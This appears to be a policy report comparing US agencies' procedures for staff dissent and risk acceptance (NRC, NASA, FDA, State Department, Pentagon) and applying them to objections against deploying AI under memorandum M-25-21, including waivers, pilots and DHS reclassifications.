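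In the board's account, managers never clearly heard the engineers' warning. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, sent a request for images through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain of command. Managers thought the engineers wanted the images but that the flight didn't need them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked other managers, but not the damage team, whether they required the images, and ended the effort when none said yes. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it because, he later explained, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. When the team finished its analysis, another manager gave the mission managers a short spoken summary that left out most of the uncertainty.

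The board also found that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the photographs that might have shown it. A reviewer of an AI system is in the same position if the official wants proof of a fault before paying for the test that would find it.

Under a formal procedure, Rocha would have known where to send the request, and someone would have had to answer it. The answer might have been the same, because earlier shuttles had survived foam strikes and managers had come to think of the strikes as a maintenance problem.

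### Nuclear regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, has one procedure for disputes before it makes a decision and another for disputes after it.

Before the NRC issues an important document, the draft goes to a list of staff who each sign if they agree. Under the non-concurrence process (NRC, 2020), an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse to sign and explain why on a form. Other employees need a manager's permission to take part, and contractors can't use the process.

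The employee normally has to try an informal discussion first. If that fails, a coordinator and the employee agree on a short summary of the issues, so that nobody spends weeks answering the wrong objection. The manager one level above the official who will sign the document then decides how to respond. Everyone on the list receives the completed form, and people who have already agreed to the draft may change their minds. Sharing the form could also prompt others to say what they know, as a single dissenter did in experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues.

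The official normally waits until this is finished before signing the document, but in rare cases can sign sooner after consulting the director of the office that runs the programme. Employees who want written reasons must request them by ticking a box on the form.

The process can also hide a dispute. An employee who disagrees can ask to be removed from a document's list of signatories, and then nobody has to evaluate the disagreement. The supervisor is supposed to tell the official about it, but the employee's name no longer appears on the document. Even when an employee files a non-concurrence, the final document doesn't mention it if the employee is eventually satisfied. The form stays in the NRC's records, but later readers will find it only if they know to look for it.

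Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. Under NRC (2023), the case goes to a panel, usually of three experts. The chair normally comes from outside the office deciding the case, and no member should have authority over the objector. The objector can suggest names, and the panel should normally include one of them. Panel members should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives.

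The panel only gives advice, however. The head of the office that produced the disputed position normally makes the decision and has to explain it well enough for an independent reader to follow. Contractors cannot appeal, but an employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the NRC's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners.

Filing an opinion does not suspend the NRC's position, although senior managers should act on any case that seems to involve an immediate danger to the public. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The reactors kept running during the 14 months it took the NRC to reject his opinion and then, in September 2014,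 his appeal.

### Spaceflight

NASA responded to the Columbia board mainly by creating technical authorities, specialists who oversee a project independently of its managers. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, they carry out the board's recommendation for an independent engineering authority. The board wanted that authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and the relevant ones must agree before a project manager can accept a serious safety risk.

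NASA also has a procedure for individual objectors. According to its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, NASA adopted the procedure because dissenting views had in some notable cases not reached decision-makers at the right level. Team members who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) reserves formal dissent for disagreements important enough to need a timely decision from higher management.

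Under NASA's rules for spaceflight programmes, the two sides write a joint document where possible. It records the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally, with both present. The dissenter receives the decision in writing and can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA.

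A joint document makes it harder for a manager to reduce a careful analysis to a reassuring sentence, as happened with Columbia. NASA has not set a deadline for the decision. If possible, the two sides should settle the dispute before the project goes ahead, but a project manager may proceed "at risk" while the dispute continues if the next level of management knows.

### Medical devices and diplomacy

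The Food and Drug Administration's device centre decides whether companies can sell products such as pacemakers and diagnostic software. An FDA regulation lets any employee ask for a supervisor to review another employee's decision (Shapiro and Ritsick, 2012, *A Difference of Opinion*), and the centre built its own procedure on that right. A reviewer who disagrees with a colleague or manager registers the disagreement through the centre's ombudsman, and a higher manager assesses it. The reviewer can then appeal up through the centre and the wider agency, according to Citeline's *Regulatory News In Brief*, which adds that the 2012 version of the procedure replaced a much longer one from 2009. FDA's *Resolution of Internal Differences of Opinion in Regulatory Decision-Making* covers how staff should document the competing findings and opinions.

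The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats and other American staff can use it to challenge a foreign policy, and their messages go to the department's top officials. The Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state, writes the replies. The department's long-standing rules forbid reprisals. They also call for an acknowledgement within two working days and a full reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days.

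| | NRC, before a decision | NRC, after a decision | NASA | FDA device centre | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Staff who worked on the draft, others with permission | Nearly all staff, and contractors | Any team member | Centre staff | American staff |
| Who decides | The manager above the signing official | The head of the office responsible, advised by a panel | The next level of management, up to the head of NASA | A higher manager | Nobody has to rule, but Policy Planning replies |
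| Deadline | 11–15 business days | 11–21 business days | None fixed | Set for particular steps | Normally 30–60 working days |
| Does work stop? | Normally | No | The manager may go ahead at risk | Not automatically | No |
| Written reasons | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the file | Yes |
| Published | If the objector asks and managers agree | If the objector asks and managers agree | Not routinely | Not routinely | Not routinely |

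The two NRC deadlines are targets from March 2026, and much shorter than the ones they replaced.

### How well the procedures work

None of the four agencies appears to publish a regular count of how often objectors succeed, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases and audits.

In 2024 NASA changed its plan for bringing two astronauts home because its experts disagreed. The astronauts had flown to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which leaked helium and lost several thrusters on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could return them safely, but some NASA engineers doubted that anyone understood the thruster problem well enough. On 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return empty, citing uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence". The capsule landed two weeks later.

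The safe landing doesn't prove the doubters wrong, just as 24 flights without a loss before Challenger didn't prove the shuttle safe. NASA's announcement did not mention a formal dissent, so the case is weak evidence about the appeal procedure. It is better evidence for NASA's practice of requiring technical experts to agree before a crew flies. That practice made unresolved doubt a reason not to fly, whereas on Columbia it had been a reason not to take the photographs.

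A recent dissent at the NRC did not prevail. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, including a new test for whether an inspector's finding is more than minor. Their paper acknowledged a non-concurrence about that test. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the changes in March, including the new test. The objection may have improved the proposal before it reached them, but the staff paper does not show that it did. The commissioners could at least see that someone disagreed, because the NRC requires staff to enclose the non-concurrence form with any paper that drew one.

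Members of Congress may have a harder time finding out about staff objections. In September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the agency's current overhaul of its rules. Their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) also asked for management's response to each one. If the NRC published closed cases by default, with redactions where needed, Congress would not have to ask for them.

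Auditors have found that procedures can work less well in practice than their documentation suggests. *Scientific Disagreements Regarding Medical Device Regulatory Decisions*, a 2012 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 36 disagreements at the FDA's device centre. Most of the files contained the required documents. But only three of the disagreements had arisen since the centre introduced new procedures in October 2009, too few to judge whether the procedures worked. Some managers and reviewers had received no training in them. The inspector general also found that staff perceptions about expressing disagreement made disputes harder to identify and resolve.

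The NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expected of the process and tell staff. The NRC later commissioned a study of reprisal and the fear of it, finished in June 2018, and cited the study as a reason for revising both procedures. An employee who fears retaliation can now file a differing professional opinion through a manager who agrees to act as a go-between, although the NRC warns that it may not always be able to protect the employee's identity.

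Surveys and interviews suggest that fear of retaliation is common, though they cover reports of wrongdoing or political interference more often than technical disputes. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisal or been threatened with it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2022 that four federal health agencies had no procedures for reporting political interference in their scientific work. Some staff told GAO they had not reported what they considered interference because they feared retaliation, did not know how to report it or assumed their leaders already knew. A published procedure would show staff how to report, but it would do little to reduce their fear of retaliation unless they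 saw colleagues use it without reprisal.

### Delay and obstruction

The usual complaint is that these procedures let one stubborn employee hold up everyone else. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, made a milder complaint in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), saying that the agency had been slow to resolve disputes and that many of them were "not all that safety significant". Former commissioners, managers and staff had already discussed improving the procedures at a June 2025 workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

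King is right that the procedures were slow. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days. The NRC aimed to settle differing professional opinions in 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and sometimes missed that goal. An appeal could add 18 weeks, including the time to file it. An AI vendor might retire the disputed model before such a case ended.

There is less evidence of obstruction. Staff use the two NRC procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Even if every case were frivolous, they would affect well under 1% of decisions, though one case could still hold up an important licence. The NRC also limits obstruction by refusing to hear the same point twice without significant new information, and by requiring objectors to carry out their assigned work while the case continues. However, the number of cases could be low because staff are afraid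 to object.

The NRC's new targets rely on three main changes. Staff rank each case by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already answered the same point, and work on nothing else until the case is finished. The last change could save a lot of time without making the review less careful, because panel members previously had to fit the work around their normal jobs. The old timetable gave them 75 of its 135 days to write their report.

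The NRC has not yet shown that it can settle every dispute in a month. It has tried the faster process on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so neither tested whether a panel can investigate a complicated safety problem in 21 days. The 2023 rules gave the objector up to 10 business days just to comment on the panel's summary of the issues. Nuclear News did not report whether the objectors in the two trials thought they had received a proper answer.

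Ranking cases by importance is sensible as long as the objector can contest the ranking, because the disagreement is often about how serious the risk is. NASA's managers, for example, would have ranked the foam strike on Columbia near the bottom, based on what they believed at the time.

### A procedure for AI decisions

No US agency appears to have published a dissent procedure specifically for decisions about AI. Under Vought's memorandum, the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use receives an independent reviewer's comments, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no way to appeal if the official disagrees.

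Staff at two of the four agencies could probably use existing procedures to object to buying or deploying AI. The NRC's procedures cover administrative and support matters as well as reactor safety, so an employee asked to sign off on the purchase of an AI tool could refuse and file a non-concurrence. NASA accepts a dissent from anyone who thinks a decision should change "for the good of NASA". The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes this as a broad category. The FDA device centre's procedure would cover a dispute about whether to clear a company's AI product, but probably not one about the software the centre's own reviewers use. The State Department's channel is for dissent about foreign policy.

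Other agencies could adapt these procedures instead of starting from nothing. They would have four main choices to make.

The NRC's panel is a good model for hearing an unresolved objection because it brings in people who didn't make the original decision, and the objector may choose one of them. For the hypothetical asylum translation tool, the panel might consist of a tester from another department, a Dari speaker from outside the project and a senior official who isn't responsible for the launch. A small agency may have to bring in all three from outside.

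The panel should probably not have the final word, since its members would not answer for the harm that a delay might cause. But the NRC's system has a weakness, which is that the head of the office under challenge can reject the panel's advice. If the panel sides with the objector and the office head still wants to go ahead, the decision should automatically move up a level, so that the objector doesn't have to risk annoying the same manager twice.

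The review should be short enough that managers have no reason to avoid it. The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release, and the NRC's upper target of 21 business days would use almost all of that time. For most AI systems, 10 to 15 business days is probably enough to check whether the official has answered the objection and whether someone should run another test. The panel doesn't have to run that test within the review period.

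A slow answer can also come too late to be useful. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the Dissent Channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Kabul fell 23 working days later, before the shortest normal period for a full reply had ended. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read the message and responded to it. But staff with an urgent warning shouldn't have to depend on the secretary reading messages promptly.

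The biggest gap in the existing procedures is what happens if time runs out before a disagreement is settled. If the system launches by default, managers who want it can get their way by doing nothing. If the launch stops by default, an objector can block it by drawing out the argument, and a panel can block it by avoiding a difficult decision.

How an agency treats a system during a dispute should depend on the harm it could do and whether it is already in use. If a wrong output could do serious, irreversible harm, the launch should wait until a more senior official approves it in writing or cancels it. A tool that tidies meeting notes can launch while the dispute continues. If the system is already in use, the agency could keep using it as before but not extend it to new users or purposes, unless the objector has evidence of immediate danger. Whenever someone misses a deadline, the dispute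 should go to the next level of management, along with that person's name.

The earlier rule for pausing gives a rough idea of what a wait costs. The Army's first NGC2 contract ran at about $9 million a month, so a three-week review of a project that size would cost roughly $6 million. Suppose the objection has raised the estimated chance of a serious defect to 31%, and the review would lead the agency to find and fix such a defect half the time. The wait is then worthwhile if the defect would cost more than about $40 million. A serious defect in a battlefield network could easily cost that much, but one in most office software would be very unlikely to.

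The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts differing professional opinions that contain classified information and stores them outside its ordinary document system, and the State Department's dissent channel can also carry classified messages. Secrecy is therefore no reason to go without a procedure for escalating objections, but it makes an independent panel harder to find. If the only people cleared to know about an AI system are the ones building it, nobody independent can judge the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies should choose a few outside experts and arrange their access before anyone objects, because a security clearance can easily take longer than the whole review.

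## Overriding an objection in US civilian agencies

After the last appeal, the official in charge can still decide to go ahead. For AI in US civilian agencies, the main rules for doing so are in memorandum M-25-21, which Russell Vought issued on 3 April 2025. The White House does not appear to have amended it by early December 2026, and FedScoop still treated it as current policy in October.

An official can override an objection while following every rule in M-25-21. If the agency has put all the required safeguards in place and a reviewer still thinks the system is too dangerous, the official only has to sign. The agency needs formal permission, called a waiver, only to skip a required safeguard.

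### From classification to signature

The official first decides whether the use is high-impact, which depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a consequential decision. Vought lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact when the output is used that way. They include face recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking asylum, and translation for an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision". The last of these covers the hypothetical translation tool for asylum interviews.

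An official who wants to take a listed use out of the category has to explain in writing to the chief AI officer why it doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time. A language specialist who thinks the agency has misclassified the tool can therefore write to the chief AI officer, but no one is required to reply.

A use can still be in the category even if a human makes the final decision. In its August 2026 advice on hiring, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argued more narrowly that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the result. In OPM's view, the official's own review then justifies the decision. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said the advice was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, FedScoop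 reported.

OPM's test is sensible if officials actually do the review. A recruiter who reads all 500 applications after an AI has scored them might pass it, but one who reads only the 20 that the AI ranked highest has rejected the other 480 applicants because of the ranking. An asylum officer who speaks no Dari would fail even more clearly, because the officer can't compare the English translation with what the applicant said.

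Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OPM's clear instructions but warned that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) makes a similar complaint about DHS, which has avoided the high-impact label by arguing that a human reviews the output.

If the use is high-impact, the agency has to test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and train the people who operate it. It also has to monitor the system, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. Some of these duties are easy to soften, since agencies must provide a fail-safe only "when practicable" and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The testing rule is firmer, because an agency that can't see a vendor's code must find another way to test the product, such as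 sending it queries and examining the answers, as the specialist did with the translation tool.

The person accepting the risk signs the impact assessment last, and should have the independent reviewer's comments by then. Vought wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". This avoids a backlog of decisions for senior officials, but a junior official may find it hard to refuse a project that the agency head has already announced.

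### Waivers

A chief AI officer can waive one or more safeguards for a specific AI application if meeting them would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...".

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town and an agency has a model that predicts how it will spread. People could die if the agency finished the impact assessment before using the model, so the first ground would apply. The second ground is broader. A benefits agency could argue that it can't switch off its fraud checks for three months while it sets up an appeals process, but the people those checks wrongly flag are the ones who most need to appeal. Vought did not define "unacceptable" or "critical", so the result depends heavily on the officer's judgement, though missing a launch date should not be enough by itself.

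The officer must put the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of that system in its setting. The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials and can't delegate the decision to anyone more junior. Within 30 days, the officer must report the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that Vought runs. After that, the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. An agency with no waivers must say so publicly.

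These rules make it hard to waive a safeguard without leaving a record, but the officer doesn't need anyone else's agreement to grant a waiver. OMB can receive the report after the waiver has taken effect, and the officer doesn't have to answer a staff member who had objected that the safeguard was missing.

An officer can even waive independent review, which removes the guarantee that a reviewer's objection reaches the person who signs. Agencies should at least bar officers from waiving both testing and independent review for the same system, because without either, the signer would have only the project team's assurance that the system works.

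### Pilots and reclassification

An agency that lacks a safeguard has two other ways to keep a system running, and both are easier than a waiver.

| Route | What the agency has to show | Who decides | Safeguards that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | One of the two grounds, in a written determination | The chief AI officer | All except those waived |
| Pilot | That the trial is limited in scale and duration | The chief AI officer certifies it | Those that are practicable |
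| Reclassification | That the output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | An agency official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing if the use is on the presumed list | None of those for high-impact AI |

The pilot exemption makes sense because an agency often can't test a system realistically without trying it on a small scale. People affected by a pilot should be able to opt out when possible. But Vought set no limit on a pilot's length or number of users, so an agency can keep calling a system a pilot after it has become part of ordinary use.

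ICE moved a tool in the opposite direction. Its system for capturing and analysing licence plates became operational in September 2025, but in July 2026 the department's inventory listed it as a pilot, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE gave no reason. If it has cut the tool back to a genuine trial, it should be able to say how many officers are using it and when the trial will end. Drivers can't easily opt out of having their plates photographed.

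DHS uses reclassification much more often. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department had taken nearly half of these 97 uses out of the category. For most of the 46, it said the AI merely supported a decision.

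One of them was ELITE, a tool built by Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that ELITE only outputs addresses in a standard format. Whether that argument works depends on whether officers confirm the address from another source before they visit. If they do, the tool has probably just saved some typing, but if they don't, a wrong address could lead them to the wrong family.

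In the July update, Customs and Border Protection removed a mobile identity service for travellers from the high-impact category and deleted the information it had entered about safeguards. FedScoop found no justification for the change. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each determination, so the agency seems not to have complied unless it published one elsewhere. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the "most troubling entry in the set".

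The Department of Homeland Security did explain why it had downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to help detect fraud, saying the tool was an advanced search function whose output was not a principal basis for any decision. Reclassification can also add safeguards, as when the department moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool into the high-impact category.

The same update showed that ICE had been using a real-time translation tool since June 2025. The department classed the tool, which was used in immigration interviews, as high-impact, but the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the measures against them. But for the first year, an outside translator who wanted to challenge the tool could not have learned from the inventory that it was in use.

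### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop then contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had one of the better results, filling in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. These withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect, though the completed forms don't prove that the testing was good. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.

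Other agencies' statements were harder to reconcile with their records. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the independent review as not completed and the monitoring protocols as still in progress. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but its inventory had no information about an appeals process for either.

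The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. They were two versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records-management system. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements.

These downgrades may well have been right. An AI office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the agencies may have been too cautious when they first classified it. But someone could use the same assistant to rank staff for dismissal. An agency that downgrades a general-purpose tool should say which uses the decision covers and require a new decision before staff use the tool for anything more serious.

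The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to the reporters. Homeland Security had spent more than 50 days in a partial government shutdown, which probably explains some of the delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. The Department of Transportation was still catching up in July, when it gave its offices up to six months to list AI that predated its new policy.

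FedScoop described only one waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

Most of the 20 or so agency compliance plans covered in FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. Labor, Veterans Affairs and two smaller agencies said they had found no use that needed a waiver.

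Agencies could be granting so few waivers because they meet all the requirements, but they could just as easily be reclassifying the difficult cases, calling them pilots, or carrying on without either a safeguard or a waiver. The low number is therefore almost no evidence about how safe the systems are. It also doesn't show how often officials override their staff, because an official can do that without a waiver.

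The figures show that agencies prefer reclassifying AI uses to waiving the safeguards. DHS alone had removed 46 uses from the high-impact category by January, while FedScoop described only one waiver across the government. Anyone investigating how agencies avoid the safeguards should start with the reclassifications. That would be easier if agencies kept each use's earlier classification and safeguard entries in the inventory when they changed them.

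### Homeland Security's power to waive prohibitions

A revised DHS directive took effect in September 2026. According to FedScoop, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses of AI. This power is broader than the one in M-25-21, which only allows an officer to waive safeguards.

One of the department's bans covers improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and improper predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour. The same month, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could be used to monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before it happened. ICE said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive. It might not need a waiver, because it could argue that the monitoring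 is proper.

The directive requires waivers to be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". M-25-21 is a government-wide policy, so the officer can still skip its safeguards for high-impact AI only by meeting one of its two grounds and reporting to OMB. But M-25-21 doesn't list forbidden uses, so it offers little protection beyond the ordinary safeguards if the officer waives one of the department's own bans. An objector would then have to find another law or policy that forbids the use.

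Bowman said, "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil-rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought any competent officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

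There is a reasonable case for some power of this kind. Nobody can foresee every emergency when writing a ban, and a rule against large-scale tracking of people could hinder a search for hurricane survivors. The department could also repeal its own ban, which might do more damage than a waiver for one case.

But repeal would change the text that staff and the public read. A waiver can leave the ban in the directive while the department does what the ban forbids, and a privacy officer who cites the ban in an objection may not know that it no longer applies. For emergencies, the department could let the officer who grants waivers lift a ban for 30 days, if that officer tells the privacy and civil-rights offices immediately. Any longer exception should need those offices' agreement or a published decision by the secretary.

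### The Social Security database

An official may have to write very little to accept a grave risk, as a 2025 case that did not concern AI shows. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to copy Numident, the Social Security Administration's master database of personal information, to a cloud environment.

The public account comes largely from Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer. In August 2025 his lawyers sent Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) to congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. The disclosure alleged gross mismanagement, violations of law and a substantial threat to public health and safety.

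According to Borges, the agency's information security office refused the request. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Warns of Possible DOGE-Related Social Security Data Leak* reports that DOGE staff then went to Michael Russo, an agency official affiliated with DOGE, who replied "Approved". Borges said that nobody consulted him about the copy and that no independent system recorded who was using the data. CPO Magazine reported that agency staff had rated the request "high risk" because of the "potential catastrophic impact" if outsiders got in. The agency's policy strongly discouraged such copies but did not forbid them, and it left the decision on high-risk requests to the chief information officer.

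That officer was Aram Moghaddassi, who had also come from DOGE. In July Moghaddassi gave the project a provisional authorization to operate. In the decision, which NPR (2025) saw, Moghaddassi "determined the business need is higher than the security risk" and wrote, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation."

The Social Security Administration replied that the copy had stayed inside its secure environment, where senior career officials had administrative access and its information security team oversaw the system. It also said it knew of no compromise. The reply contradicts Borges's claim that the environment had no independent controls, and outsiders would need the access logs to tell who was right. Even if the reply is accurate, it doesn't explain why the agency needed the copy.

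In the reported sentence, Moghaddassi doesn't say what the business need was. Borges said he later heard that the aim was to improve how the agency exchanged data with the rest of government. A rough calculation shows why the reason matters. If a leak cost each of 300 million people $10 in wasted time, the total would be $3 billion, so a 1% chance of a leak would have an expected cost of $30 million. An official who accepts that risk should be able to name a benefit worth more than $30 million and explain why the agency couldn't get it with less data or with an independent access log.

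The phrase "I accept all risks" is also misleading. An official can take responsibility for the decision, but the people in the database would suffer the identity theft. They had no say in the decision and could not easily change their dates of birth or their parents' names.

Even if the project had been a high-impact use of AI, M-25-21 might not have produced a better explanation, because it doesn't require the signer to give reasons. It would have required a written justification for a waiver. It makes little sense to require reasons for skipping one safeguard but not for going ahead despite a warning of catastrophe. Whenever a reviewer's objection is unresolved, the signer should have to state the benefit of going ahead, answer the objection and explain why a safer alternative wouldn't be adequate.

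Borges later left the agency, according to The Jackpot's *Social Security Whistleblower Quits After Saying Americans’ Data Was Compromised*, a blog post that collects press coverage. In a later interview with PBS NewsHour, Borges distinguished the disclosure about Numident from a more recent court filing, so the filing shouldn't be treated as confirmation of Borges's allegations.

### One signature or two

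Moghaddassi approved a request from his former team. Chief AI officers face a milder conflict of interest because they both promote AI and enforce the safeguards. If their superiors judge them by how many AI systems the agency adopts, they have a reason to grant waivers. At DHS, the same person was chief information officer and chief AI officer when the department published its 2025 compliance plan, so that official could also be responsible for the computer systems the AI runs on.

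Giving the power to one person still has advantages. Everyone knows who made the decision, and the officer sees every request and can treat similar cases alike. In an emergency, getting one signature is faster than getting two. Two signers may also each assume that the other has checked the evidence.

How much a second signature helps depends on whether the second person actually reviews the request. Suppose a chief AI officer approves 40% of unjustified waiver requests and 90% of justified ones, and a second official would approve them at the same rates.

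| Who must approve | Unjustified waivers granted, out of 100 requests | Justified waivers granted, out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The chief AI officer alone | 40 | 90 |
| Both, if the second official checks independently | 16 | 81 |
| Both, if the second official copies the first half the time | 28 | 85 or 86 |

The independent check prevents 24 bad waivers and blocks nine good ones. That is a good trade-off when a bad waiver could lead to a wrongful detention, but perhaps a poor one for a tool that searches old documents. These figures are illustrative, and a second signer who works for the first would probably copy the first signer's decision much more than half the time.

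FedScoop reported that a Department of Transportation committee on safety, rights and security advises the chief data and AI officer on whether a use of AI could have significant effects, and also reports its findings to the department's AI governance board. The committee can't block a decision, but reporting to the board makes it hard for the officer to keep its advice from other senior officials. DHS instead has its chief AI officer coordinate waivers with the senior AI official in the part of the department concerned. That official may know the system well, but probably also wants it to go ahead.

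For most waivers, advice like Transportation's is probably enough. A second signature is worth the delay when the officer wants to waive testing or independent review, or to lift a ban. The second signer should be a privacy, civil-rights or safety official, depending on the risk, and should not report to the chief AI officer. NASA's technical authorities play a similar role.

If the two officials disagree, the decision could go to the deputy secretary, who already chairs the AI governance board in large agencies under M-25-21. In an emergency, the chief AI officer could sign the waiver alone, but it would lapse after two weeks unless the second official had agreed.

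The same rule should apply when an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, or when it extends a pilot beyond its planned end. If only waivers needed a second signature, agencies would have even more reason to avoid requesting them.

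## Overriding an objection in US defence

Vought wants civilian agencies to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. The US military, by contrast, requires more senior officials to sign off on greater physical risks. An engineer who shows that a hazard is worse than colleagues thought can therefore change who makes the decision.

### Severity, probability and the signature

Military programmes rate the hazards of everything from aircraft to ammunition under a safety standard called MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense published the main text, *MIL-STD-882E*, in 2012. The current version is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

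Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be. A catastrophic accident could kill or permanently and totally disable someone. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A marginal one could make someone miss a day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm. The engineers then rate how likely the accident is over the life of one item, such as a truck. The percentages below are the standard's examples, and the matrix comes from slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

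| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

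Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the level of a risk determines who can accept it. A programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk. A Serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and a High risk goes to the military service's acquisition chief. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive officers, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The new executives will presumably take over decisions on Serious risks.

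Someone must accept the risk before any people or equipment are exposed to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*. This gives soldiers a say in the decision, but not civilians whom the system might harm. M-25-21 gives asylum seekers no comparable say.

Suppose the Army wants driverless supply trucks, and a tester objects that their camera software misses one in every 500 crouching people. Each truck will meet someone in its path about 200 times over its service life, and every miss is fatal.

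| Design | Chance that one truck kills someone | Rating | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 33% | Frequent, High | Service acquisition chief |
| With a separate radar brake that catches 99 of 100 misses | 0.4% | Occasional, High | Service acquisition chief |
| With the brake, and fences that cut encounters to 20 | 0.04% | Remote, Serious | Program executive officer |

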